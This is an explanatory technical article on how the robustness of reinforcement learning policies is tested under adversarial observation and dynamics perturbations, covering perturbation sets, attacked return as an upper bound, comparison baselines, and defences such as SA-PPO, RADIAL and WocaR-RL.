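# Attacks and baselines for evaluating adversarially robust reinforcement learning policies

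## How the robustness of a policy is tested

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting in an environment and collecting numerical rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Researchers call a policy robust if it keeps earning reward when an adversary interferes within stated limits, for instance by adding small errors to a robot's sensor readings. To test robustness, they freeze the trained policy, attack it and measure the reward it still earns. That reward depends on the quality of both the attack and the policy, and much of the difficulty of the subject lies in separating their effects.

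### Policies, values and critics

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s′) for that move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces a reward further for each step it is delayed. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. It is deterministic if it gives all the probability to one action in each state, and stochastic if it spreads the probability over several.

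The return is the discounted sum of rewards over a run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, although experimental papers mostly report the undiscounted total for an episode, which is one run from start to finish. The value function V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows the policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Nobody can compute either function exactly except in very small problems, so a neural network, called the critic, estimates them from experience. Training algorithms use critics to improve a policy. Several attacks also use them to choose the perturbation that appears to reduce the return most, so a poor critic weakens these attacks.

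A few algorithms are used often. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the Q-function and picks the action with the highest estimate, which suits tasks with a small set of actions, such as Atari video games. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts a policy network directly, guided by a critic that estimates V, and uses a clipping rule to keep each step small. SAC (soft actor-critic) trains a stochastic policy from stored experience, using critics that estimate Q, and rewards the policy for randomness as well as for doing the task. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) lists PPO and SAC among the most effective current methods.

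Many published tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In its locomotion tasks, the agent reads joint angles and velocities and sets a torque at each joint to move a simulated body forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two and Ant has four. The observation has 11 numbers for Hopper and 376 for Humanoid. Reward comes mostly from forward speed, so a body that falls early earns little, and one that runs backwards can end with a negative total reward.

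### An adversary between the state and the policy

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard formulation of the problem, the state-adversarial MDP. At each step, the adversary, which knows the true state s, picks a false state ŝ = ν(s) from a perturbation set B(s). The policy receives ŝ and draws an action a from π(· | ŝ). The environment then moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and returns the reward R(s, a, s′). In the paper's example, a car with a faulty GPS reading plans its route from the reported position and hits a wall at its actual position.

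Without B(s) the adversary could show anything at all and the problem would become trivial. In their experiments B(s) is a norm ball, all points whose largest coordinate differs from the true state by at most ε, and ε is the budget. This remains the common choice: *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) adopts it, following most related research. (A Wasserstein ball limits probability distributions instead of single points.)

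A partially observable MDP is enough to model unreliable sensors, because it assigns each observation a fixed probability in each state. An adversary requires a new model because it chooses observations to suit the policy it is attacking, so their probabilities are not fixed until the adversary's strategy is specified.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they target the state, the action, the reward or the model. An action attack alters the command after the policy has issued it. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state, but the adversary picks the transition probabilities from an allowed set, which is the natural way to model a heavier limb or a slippery floor. In a two-player Markov game, the opponent acts on the environment itself, for example by pushing the agent's body. Robustness to one of these adversaries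 does not automatically imply robustness to the others, although papers on all of them use the phrase "robust reinforcement learning".

An observation attack can only make the agent take actions that its own policy would take for some observation in B(s), so a policy that ignores its observations is immune. A test environment can accidentally make such a policy optimal. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) set up a twelve-decision version of the Atari game Freeway and found that, on the default settings, a fixed sequence of actions was optimal and no perturbation could hurt it. They had to make the starting position uncertain for the game to test robustness.

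### The three-state example

Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which the best ordinary policy is among the worst under attack. There are three states and two actions, stay and move on, and moving on leads from S₁ to S₂, from S₂ to S₃ and from S₃ back to S₁. The agent earns 1 for moving on from S₁ and 1 for staying in S₂ or S₃; every other choice earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary may show any state in place of any other. (The transition table printed in the paper's appendix conflicts with its reward list, but the values it reports fit the rule given here.)

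Without an adversary, the best policy is to move on in S₁ and then stay forever, which earns 100 points from any starting state. If an adversary shows the agent S₂ when the true state is S₁, and S₁ when the true state is S₂ or S₃, an agent following this policy stays in S₁, moves in S₂ and S₃, and earns zero. An agent that flips a coin at every step to decide whether to move or stay earns half a point per step on average, or 50 in total. The adversary cannot change this because the coin flip does not depend on the observation.

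| Policy | Return without an adversary, from S₁ / S₂ / S₃ | Worst-case return, from S₁ / S₂ / S₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Move on in S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃ | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Flip a coin in every state | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 |
| Always stay | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 / 33.0 / 33.3 | 33.7 / 33.0 / 33.3 |

Any other deterministic policy stays in one state and moves in another, so the adversary can always make it take the wrong action and keep its return at zero.

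Zhang and colleagues use the same example to prove that an optimal policy need not exist. An optimal policy here is one that does at least as well as every other policy from every state, when each policy faces its own worst adversary. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S₂ and S₃, as "always stay" does, so it must stay with certainty in those states. It must also stay with certainty when it sees S₁, because otherwise the adversary would show it S₁ in the other two states and bring the return below 100. Only "always stay" meets these conditions, but it earns nothing from S₁, where the coin earns 50.

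The proof covers only policies that react to the current observation, so it did not settle whether memory would help. Kaplowitz and colleagues showed that, in the same example, no policy that uses the whole history is best from every starting state either. They also proved that an optimal policy does exist once the distribution of starting states is fixed. Tests meet this condition because the simulator sets that distribution. But the ranking of two policies can depend on which distribution is used. When every episode starts in S₁, the coin beats "always stay" by 50 to 0, but when all three starting states are equally likely, "always stay" wins by about 67 to 50.

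Researchers disagree about how much the theorem matters in practice. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the best action is nearly always the same for a perturbed observation as for the true state, and that the exceptions are negligible in complex tasks. They prove that if the adversary may show only states with the same best action as the true state, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust one. In the three-state example, this rule would forbid passing S₁ off as S₂, and the ordinary policy would keep its 100. They argue that trained agents are fragile because training only approximates the optimal policy.

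*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) suggests the opposite, using a gridworld. The agent follows an exact policy with no neural network, yet it repeatedly runs into a trap when the adversary can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. Both results can be right, since neighbouring cells in a grid often need different moves, while an Atari frame with each pixel altered by 1/255 still shows the same scene. Li and colleagues' argument looks weakest for MuJoCo. Their proof assumes a finite set of actions, but with continuous torques the best action will usually shift a little with any change of state, so the condition that the best action stays identical would hold almost nowhere.

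### Attacked return as an upper bound

Call the trained policy under test, with its weights frozen, the victim policy. Its nominal return is what it earns with no adversary, its attacked return what it earns under one particular attack, and its worst-case return the lowest expected return that any adversary in the perturbation set can force. Write J(π, ν) for the expected return of policy π under adversary ν. Then for every admissible adversary ν′,

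worst-case return = min over ν of J(π, ν) ≤ J(π, ν′).

Each attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return. Suppose a paper claims that a policy's expected return never drops below 3,000 under any attack within budget ε. A single attack within that budget that lowers the expected return to 1,000 refutes the claim. If fifty attacks leave it at 4,000, the claim may be true, or all fifty may have searched badly.

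In 2020 experiments, Zhang and colleagues attacked an undefended PPO policy on Walker2d with a perturbation budget of 0.05. Its nominal return was about 4,619. Under random noise, an attack guided by the critic from training, and an attack that maximises the change in the policy's action, the return stayed between 4,469 and 4,589, a loss of about 3 per cent at most. A tester who ran only these three tests would have called the policy robust. But their Robust Sarsa attack, which first learns a new critic for the frozen policy, reduced the same policy's return to 914 with the same perturbation set.

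An attack that sharply reduces a policy's return may still fall short of the worst case. On Ant, with an attack budget of 0.15, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured a return of 5,687 for undefended PPO without an attack, 5,261 under random noise and 268 under Robust Sarsa, which left the agent barely moving. An attacker they trained against the policy with reinforcement learning lowered the return to −872 by making the agent run the wrong way. This figure, too, is only an upper bound on the worst-case return.

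An attack limited to a norm ball may leave the observation unchanged, so the nominal return is already an upper bound on the policy's worst-case return. An attack tightens this bound only if it produces a lower return, and some attacks do not. For example, the undefended Humanoid policy of 2020 averaged 5,271 without an attack and 5,648 under random noise. The bound holds for expected returns, whereas the tables give averages over 50 episodes, often with large spreads, so small differences between attacks mean little.

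If a frozen policy reacts only to the current observation, then under mild conditions there is a worst-case adversary that needs neither memory nor randomness. On a small finite problem, solving a Bellman equation for this adversary gives its exact value. The guarantee doesn't cover victim policies with memory, and an adversary that ignores the victim's memory may miss the worst case. Giving both sides memory can raise or lower the agent's value. In a two-step game devised by Kaplowitz and colleagues, the agent's equilibrium value is 0.25 when neither side may use history and 0 when both may. In their Freeway task, memory raises the agent's value from 0.759 to 0.817, compared with 0.857 when there is no adversary.

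### Two meanings of "baseline"

Papers in this field use "baseline" both for the attacks that a new attack is compared with and for the policies that a new policy is compared with, sometimes within a few pages. Zhang and colleagues use the first sense when they compare their trained attacker with "five other baseline attacks", and the second when they tabulate "ATLA agents and baselines" (ATLA is their method of training an agent and an adversary in alternation). The "three baselines" of the 2020 paper are also policies: ordinary PPO and two versions of PPO trained under attack. The 2021 paper also has a "baseline advantage function", which is part of the PPO training rule and is unrelated to either sense.

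Testers judge an attack by comparing it with a baseline attack on the same victim policy, with the same budget. The stronger attack is the one that leaves the policy with the lower return. If a new attack cannot beat random noise, its failure to hurt a defended policy is almost no evidence that the policy is robust. To judge a defence, testers compare the defended policy's return with that of a baseline policy, or comparison policy, under the same attack and budget, where a higher return is better. Without a comparison policy, a return of 2,000 under attack could reflect either the defence or a task in which any competent policy would have kept as much.

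A comparison with an undefended policy can reveal a defence's benefit only if the attack is strong enough to harm the undefended policy. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO on Walker2d with SA-PPO, which adds a training penalty when perturbations within the allowed set change the policy's action. Under an attack that used the training critic, ordinary PPO earned a reward of 4,589 and one version of SA-PPO earned 4,572, so the defence appeared to have no effect. Under the stronger Robust Sarsa attack, ordinary PPO earned 914 and the same version of SA-PPO earned 2,168.

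## Norm balls and Wasserstein balls

The return under an attack bounds the worst-case return only if the perturbation set contains that attack. Two policies described as "robust up to ε = 0.1" may need different tests, because ε is meaningless unless the shape of the set is specified. A norm ball limits how far any single state may move, whereas a Wasserstein ball limits how far a whole probability distribution may move and so permits very large shifts if they are rare.

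### Norm balls

The norm ball of radius ε around a state s is the set B(s) = {ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ ε}, where the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) uses the customary largest-coordinate norm. This makes the ball a cube, so the adversary may alter every sensor reading by up to ε at once. Under the Euclidean norm the ball is round, and the squared changes to all the readings may sum to at most ε². The two balls differ more as the number of readings n grows, because the cube's corners lie at a Euclidean distance of ε√n from the centre. That distance is about 3.3ε for Hopper's 11 readings and 19.4ε for Humanoid's 376.

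The adversary may also pick its false observation at random. In *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024) state the norm-ball limit more generally, as a requirement that the adversary's distribution over false observations give zero probability to every point outside the ball. An adversary that leaves the ball on even one step in 1,000 violates this limit.

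### Transport plans and the Wasserstein distance

Imagine two probability distributions as two piles of sand, each weighing 1 in total. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a long mathematical survey, uses this picture to explain a transport plan, which is an instruction for turning one pile into the other. For every starting point x and end point y, the plan fixes how much sand travels from x to y. It may split the sand at one point among several destinations. The ground distance d(x, y) gives the distance between two points, and the Wasserstein distance of order p between distributions P and Q is

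W_p(P, Q) = min over plans of (E[d(x, y)^p])^(1/p),

where the plan supplies the probabilities for the expectation. (The order p is a number, at least 1, and has nothing to do with the transition probability p(s′ | s, a).) At order 1 this is the average distance travelled under the cheapest plan. At order 2 it is the root-mean-square distance, which weights long journeys more heavily. At order infinity it is the longest journey that the plan makes with positive probability. The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around P contains every distribution Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε.

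Wasserstein distances of higher order penalize long moves more heavily relative to short ones. Suppose P puts half its probability at 0 and half at 1, while Q puts half at 1 and half at 2. One plan for turning P into Q moves all the probability one unit to the right. Another leaves the probability at 1 in place and moves the probability at 0 to 2. Order 1 uses the mean distance moved, which is 1 for both plans. Order 2 uses the root-mean-square distance, which is still 1 for the first plan but √(½ · 2²) ≈ 1.41 for the second. Order infinity uses the longest distance moved, which is 1 for the first plan and 2 for the second.

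The ground distance matters as much as the order. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, call it a modelling choice and suggest, for instance, distance along the available paths for a navigation task. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall might be one unit apart in a straight line but twenty units apart on foot. Moving the agent through the wall then uses 1 unit of the adversary's budget with straight-line distance but 20 with walking distance, which nearly rules the move out when the budget is small.

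### A deterministic next state with a budget of 0.1

In MuJoCo the state and the action together fix the next state, so the reference distribution puts all its probability on one point s′. Only one transport plan then exists for any target Q, since all the sand starts in the same place. The minimum drops out and

W_p = (E[d(s′, y)^p])^(1/p), with y drawn from Q.

At order infinity, W_∞ ≤ ε means that Q gives no probability to points farther than ε from s′. When the ground distance is the norm, this is the norm-ball condition.

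At finite orders the adversary can trade distance against probability. If it shifts the next state by m with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, the constraint becomes q · m^p ≤ ε^p, so q can be at most (ε/m)^p. For ε = 0.1 the largest permitted probabilities are:

| Shift | Norm ball (order ∞) | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
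| 10 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Even a probability of 0.01 adds up, because the adversary gets the same budget again at every step. Suppose that a shift of 1 always makes a walking robot fall. Over 100 steps, the order-2 adversary leaves the robot standing with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The order-1 adversary leaves it standing about 3 times in 100,000. The norm-ball adversary can't make this shift, so it can make the robot fall only if shifts of 0.1 or less are enough.

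Whether the set should include rare large shifts depends on which failures the tester wants to examine. Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019) argue in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* for including them, because a simulator can be useful if it is slightly wrong all the time or badly wrong occasionally, but not if it is often badly wrong.

### Why a norm-ball attack can refute but not support

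Take any reference distribution and let the adversary move each outcome by at most ε. The moves themselves form a transport plan in which no journey exceeds ε, so the average journey doesn't exceed ε either, and neither does the root-mean-square journey or that of any other order. The norm-ball adversary therefore stays inside the Wasserstein ball of the same radius. More generally, W_p never falls as p rises, and so the balls are nested:

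order ∞ (the norm ball) ⊆ order 2 ⊆ order 1.

*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves both steps for supervised learning. If the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values, the worst expected loss under norm-ball perturbations equals that over the order-infinity Wasserstein ball and is no greater than that over a Wasserstein ball of finite order.

A larger set gives the adversary at least as much power, so

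worst-case return over the Wasserstein ball ≤ worst-case return over the norm ball ≤ return under any norm-ball attack.

Suppose a paper claims a minimum expected return for all dynamics in an order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1. An attack that shifts each next state by at most 0.1 can refute the claim. If every such attack fails, the claim has been tested only in the part of the ball where all shifts are small, and not against a shift of 1 with probability 0.01. A proven lower bound for the Wasserstein ball also holds for the norm ball of the same radius, but an attack that needs rare large shifts can't refute a norm-ball claim.

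Experience with image classifiers suggests that this mistake is easy to make. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note that even papers that used Wasserstein balls to motivate their training method evaluated it with norm-ball attacks. They also explain why the Wasserstein adversary is stronger. It can make small changes to images that are close to being misclassified and use the budget it saves on images that need larger changes, whereas the norm-ball adversary can't transfer budget between images. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding strategy is to leave most next states alone and use the budget on the few shifts that reduce the agent's reward the most per unit of distance.

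The inclusion holds only if both balls surround the same object and use the same norm and radius. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (Hou, Pang and colleagues, 2020) uses Euclidean distance as the ground distance. An attack on Hopper that changes every coordinate of the next state by ε moves it a Euclidean distance of 3.3ε, which is outside a ball of radius ε, so a drop in return would not refute robustness within that ball. Radii also need checking because Abdullah and colleagues use ε to limit the squared order-2 distance, so their ε of 0.1 corresponds to a radius of about 0.32.

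### Observations, next states and averages

A ball can surround the observation, as in the state-adversarial MDP. It is usually a norm ball, but a Wasserstein ball around the true observation would also make sense as a model of a sensor that is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong.

A ball can instead surround the distribution of next states. Hou and colleagues start from reference dynamics P₀ and let the adversary substitute any dynamics P with

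W_p(P(· | s, a), P₀(· | s, a)) ≤ ε for every state s and action a.

*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) mentions balls around rewards as well.

When states and actions are continuous, limiting the distance at every state and action requires infinitely many constraints. Abdullah and colleagues replace these with a single limit on the average squared order-2 Wasserstein distance over sampled state-action pairs. They collect the pairs by running a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random in the reference simulator.

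Averaging enlarges the set, because an adversary that respects the limit at every pair also respects it on average, but not vice versa. Suppose the squared distance may average 0.01 (a radius of 0.1) and some group of pairs makes up 1 per cent of the sample. An adversary that changes nothing elsewhere can use a squared distance of 1 on that group, which is enough to shift those next states by 1 with certainty. The pair-by-pair limit would allow that shift only with probability 0.01. The set also depends on the policy used for sampling. A walker that acts at random soon falls over, so the sample contains few states from a steady run, and changes to the dynamics there barely count toward the average.

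Abdullah and colleagues narrow this loophole by letting the adversary vary only the simulator's parameters, such as masses and lengths, which affect many states together. But the inclusion argument then fails, because there may be no choice of parameters that produces the shifts of a given norm-ball attack. Such an attack lies outside the set and cannot refute the claim.

### Rectangular sets

A set of dynamics is rectangular if the adversary can choose the next-state distribution for each state-action pair independently of its choices at other pairs. The name comes from the shape of the set. If two pairs occur equally often and the adversary can shift the next state by up to 0.1 at each, its options form a square whose far corner is (0.1, 0.1). If only the average of the two shifts must be 0.1 or less, the set is not rectangular, because a larger shift at one pair leaves less for the other.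 The options then form a triangle that also contains (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). Hou and colleagues use a rectangular limit.

Rectangularity makes the worst case computable one step at a time. For a fixed policy π,

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · min over P in the ball at (s, a) of E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from P.

Each minimum involves only one pair, so solving them separately gives a consistent adversary. If the limit applied to an average instead, the separate solutions could together exceed the budget, and the recursion would fail. The per-state norm ball on observations is rectangular in the same sense, so a Bellman equation also exists for the worst observation adversary. A budget for the whole episode would require an extra state variable to track the remaining budget.

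Rectangularity makes the adversary less realistic. If a robot's leg is heavier than the simulator assumes, it is heavier in every state. A rectangular adversary can choose the mass separately in each state, making the leg heavy when the robot lifts it and light when the robot needs its weight for balance. The resulting worst-case return may be far below the return under any single fixed mass, so it is a pessimistic bound for a tester who cares about a fixed but unknown mass.

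### Why observation attacks do not test claims about dynamics

An attack on the dynamics changes the effect of the policy's action but leaves its observations accurate, whereas an observation attack changes only which action the policy picks. For example, suppose a car should stay on the centre line of a road. Its sideways position is x, its steering correction is a, and its next position is x + a. The car starts at x = 0, and at each step the adversary may either misreport its position by up to 0.1 or push it sideways by up to 0.1.

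One policy steers back by the reported offset. If the car is at x and the report is wrong by e, the next position is x − (x + e) = −e. If the report is correct and the adversary pushes the car by w, the next position is w. The car stays within 0.1 of the centre either way. Another policy ignores the report and drives straight ahead, so it gets a perfect score under every observation attack. If the adversary pushes the car by 0.1 in the same direction at each step, however, the car is 2 units from the centre after 20 steps. An observation test therefore ranks this policy at least as high as the one that steers, while a dynamics test ranks it lower.

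Hou and colleagues prove that, under continuity and compactness conditions, their rectangular Wasserstein problem has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Such a policy may not exist when observations are false, as in the three-state example.

Hou and colleagues describe their method as connecting disturbances of the dynamics with disturbances of the state. The disturbed state is the one the environment actually enters next, so the method is not an observation attack, although the wording can suggest one. The agent sees its new state correctly and has to continue from there.

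### Divergences and total variation

Some perturbation sets limit how much probabilities change, regardless of the distance between states. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from a reference P is the expected value of log(Q(y)/P(y)), with y drawn from Q. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Both are f-divergences, which compare the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome. Renumbering the states would not change any f-divergence, but it could change a Wasserstein distance, which depends on which states are close together.

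KL divergence is infinite whenever Q gives probability to an outcome that P rules out. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two distributions, each concentrated on a different point. The order-1 Wasserstein distance between them is the distance between the points, but the KL divergence is infinite however close the points are. A KL ball of any finite radius around a deterministic next state therefore contains only the reference itself, so every policy that passes the ordinary test also passes the test with a KL ball. A total-variation ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary move probability 0.1 to any state, whether that state is 0.001 or 1,000 away. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* points out that most of the literature on total variation also excludes outcomes that are impossible under the reference, which again leaves the adversary unable to change deterministic dynamics.

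KL sets are a meaningful constraint when the reference is random. If a robot slips with probability 0.01, a KL budget of 0.1 lets the adversary raise this to about 0.08, whether the slip is a centimetre or a metre. That suits a tester who knows which failures can happen but is unsure how often they do. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) combines the two kinds of limit, using Wasserstein distance for adversarial noise and KL divergence for the error from estimating a distribution from a finite sample.

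Nakanishi and colleagues apply an f-divergence to the observation adversary. They start from a reference distribution ρ(ŝ | s) for the sensor noise, such as a Gaussian, which a norm ball cannot represent because it has no outer edge. Their adversary picks a distribution ν of false observations that minimises

E[Q(s, a)] + α · D_f(ν, ρ),

where a is the policy's action after it sees ŝ, and α sets the price of departing from the expected noise. With KL divergence the best choice has a closed form: ν(ŝ | s) is proportional to ρ(ŝ | s) · exp(−E[Q(s, a)]/α). Suppose the sensor gives a correct reading with probability 0.99 and a misleading one with probability 0.01, and the misleading one costs the agent 10 points of future reward. At α = 10 the adversary shows the misleading reading about 2.7 per cent of the time, and at α = 2 about 60 per cent. A reading with zero probability under ρ stays impossible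 at any price.

Nakanishi and colleagues cannot compute this distribution exactly for continuous observations, so they draw a limited number of candidates from ρ and choose among them with weights that favour low Q. They acknowledge that this approximation is biased and has high variance. It also tends to miss damaging readings that are rare under ρ, because these seldom appear among the candidates. A second version of their adversary takes ρ to be uniform over a norm ball. With a fixed probability it shows the observation in the ball that appears worst according to Q, and otherwise it adds uniform noise. Since this adversary never leaves the ball, the return under it is an upper bound on the worst-case return within the ball. Gaussian noise gives no such guarantee, because it can produce observations outside the ball.

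## The policies a robust agent is compared with

After fixing the perturbation set, a tester has to choose which other policies to test under the same attacks. A useful comparison policy differs from the victim policy in only one respect, so that a gap between their returns can be attributed to that difference.

### What each comparison isolates

An undefended policy shows what the defence contributes, provided that it uses the same learning algorithm, network and number of training steps. In 2021, some of the agents that Zhang and colleagues trained had a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from earlier observations. Others had a feedforward network, which reacts only to the current one. To keep the effect of memory apart from the effect of the defence, they trained undefended PPO in both forms. They trained 21 agents for every method, attacked all of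 them in six ways and reported the agent with median robustness. The table gives that agent's lowest average return under any of the six attacks. (HalfCheetah is another MuJoCo running task.)

| Training method | Network | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | feedforward | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| PPO | LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| PPO trained under a critic-guided attack | feedforward | 291 | 733 | −672 | 447 |
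| SA-PPO | feedforward | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA | feedforward | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA | LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with SA-PPO's penalty | LSTM | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Adding an LSTM barely helps undefended PPO, but it raises ATLA's return on Walker2d by about 1,000. ATLA beats SA-PPO on that task with an LSTM but loses to it with a feedforward network. According to the paper's text, feedforward ATLA beats SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but this contradicts the paper's own table. Anyone who compared only LSTM ATLA with feedforward SA-PPO would credit the training method with a gain that depends on the network.

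Comparing a defended policy with one trained on random noise shows whether training on worst-case observation errors helps more than training on inaccurate observations in general. Worst-case errors can have a much larger effect than random ones. Suppose an action is the sum of n sensor readings. An adversary that raises every reading by ε shifts the action by nε, whereas independent uniform noise between −ε and ε typically shifts it by about ε√(n/3). The ratio is √(3n), which is about 6 for Hopper's 11 readings and 34 for Humanoid's 376. If a defended policy does no better than a noise-trained one, training against the adversary has added no measurable benefit. Zhang and colleagues left noise-trained policies out of their main tables in both 2020 and 2021, so those tables don't show how much of the gain noise alone would have produced.

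A third kind of comparison policy trains on harmful observations that an attack finds by following a gradient at each training step. This is the standard way to defend image classifiers, so the comparison shows whether a defence designed for reinforcement learning works better than one borrowed from image classification. Finally, comparison with a policy from a leading robust method shows whether a new defence improves on existing ones.

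### Early adversarial training

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that naively training agents on gradient-attacked observations was unstable or added little robustness. On Walker2d, PPO's return without attacks fell from 4,619 to −11 when trained with attacks on half of the steps, and to −113 with attacks on every step. On Hopper, it fell from 3,167 to 174 and 6, respectively. Pong scores range from −21 to 21. DQN agents trained with attacks on half of the frames scored 10.1 without attacks, down from 21, and still scored −21 under attack.

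These results are dated, and they partly reflect a poor training attack. PPO's critic estimates only V, so the attack searched for the false observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ), which is the value of actually being in ŝ. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the effect of an observation attack depends instead on the value of taking the action π(ŝ) in the true state s. When they trained with a different critic-guided attack in 2021, nominal return on Walker2d was 4,058, close to ordinary PPO's 4,472. However, the table above shows a large gain under attack only on HalfCheetah.

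Li, Lv and colleagues (*On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, 2026) had much more success with a training attack that uses noisy gradient steps to find the observation that most changes the policy's action distribution. A collapsed adversarially trained policy is therefore too weak a baseline today.

### The objectives of the standard robust methods

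**SA-Reg** is the penalty that turns PPO into SA-PPO. It comes from a theorem of Zhang and colleagues on how much value a policy can lose to its worst adversary:

largest loss of value at any state ≤ α · max over s and ŝ ∈ B(s) of D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)),

where D_TV is total variation and α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, although no policy can lose more than 100 points. The bound is thus informative only if total variation stays below about 0.005. It gives a reason to penalise changes in the action, but hardly a guarantee for a trained network.

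For PPO in continuous tasks, the policy draws actions from a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and a covariance matrix Σ that does not depend on the state. The penalty, which uses KL divergence in place of total variation, is then

½ · sum over sampled states s of max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)),

and a weight κ sets its strength. The gradient of the inner expression is zero at ŝ = s, so an ordinary gradient search that starts from the true state never moves. Zhang and colleagues either add noise to the search or compute an upper bound on the maximum by convex relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simpler outer bounds. The DQN version penalises any perturbation that lets another action's Q-value overtake that of the preferred action.

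SA-Reg measures how far the action moves, regardless of how much the change reduces return. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both are safe without an attack, but under attack even a slight change of direction can be fatal on the route near the bomb. Increasing the penalty's weight, κ, does not solve this. When Zhang and colleagues raised κ on Hopper, SA-PPO never matched their best ATLA agents, and at κ = 1 its nominal return fell to 1,436.

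**RADIAL**, from Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, mixes the ordinary training loss with an adversarial one:

L = κ · L_nominal + (1 − κ) · L_adversarial.

To compute the adversarial loss, they pass the whole norm ball through the network as intervals, layer by layer. This gives a lower and an upper bound on each output. In DQN, for the action a that the agent took and each alternative y, the loss adds

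max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)) · max(0, Q_upper(s, y) − Q_lower(s, a) + η),

where η is half the first factor. Suppose "up" has a Q-value of 10 and "down" has 4, and a perturbation can change either by at most 2. "Down" can then reach 6 and "up" can't fall below 8, but the margin η = 3 still leaves a loss of 6 · 1 = 6. If "down" were worth 9.8, the intervals would overlap heavily, yet the loss would be only 0.2 · 3.9 = 0.78, since confusing two nearly equal actions costs little.

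The PPO version works with the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's average. For an action with a positive advantage, RADIAL puts into the PPO loss the lowest probability that the bounds allow under any perturbation. For a negative advantage it uses the highest. Training then raises the guaranteed probability of good actions and lowers the possible probability of bad ones. (Oikarinen and colleagues also introduced Greedy Worst-Case Reward, an evaluation measure for tasks with discrete actions.)

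**WocaR-RL**, the method of Liang and colleagues, learns a second critic for the value under attack. Let A(s′) be the set of actions that the policy would take for some observation in B(s′). The worst-case critic Q_w aims to satisfy

Q_w(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ ∈ A(s′) of Q_w(s′, a′)].

The minimum at every future step is what separates this from SA-Reg and RADIAL, because an action now looks bad if it leads somewhere an attacker could exploit later. The policy minimises

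L_RL − κ₁ · E[Σₐ π(a | s) Q_w(s, a)] + κ₂ · E[w(s) · max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))],

where L_RL is the ordinary loss and D is a distance between action distributions. The weight w(s) is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-value in s. In Pong it is large when the ball is near the paddle, and small when the choice of action hardly matters.

Liang and colleagues use convex relaxation to find a set that contains A(s′) and possibly other actions. An exact solution with this set would give a lower bound on the true worst-case value. But their trained critic only estimates that solution, and with continuous actions they approximate the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent. They use the critic to guide training, but its estimates are not certified lower bounds.

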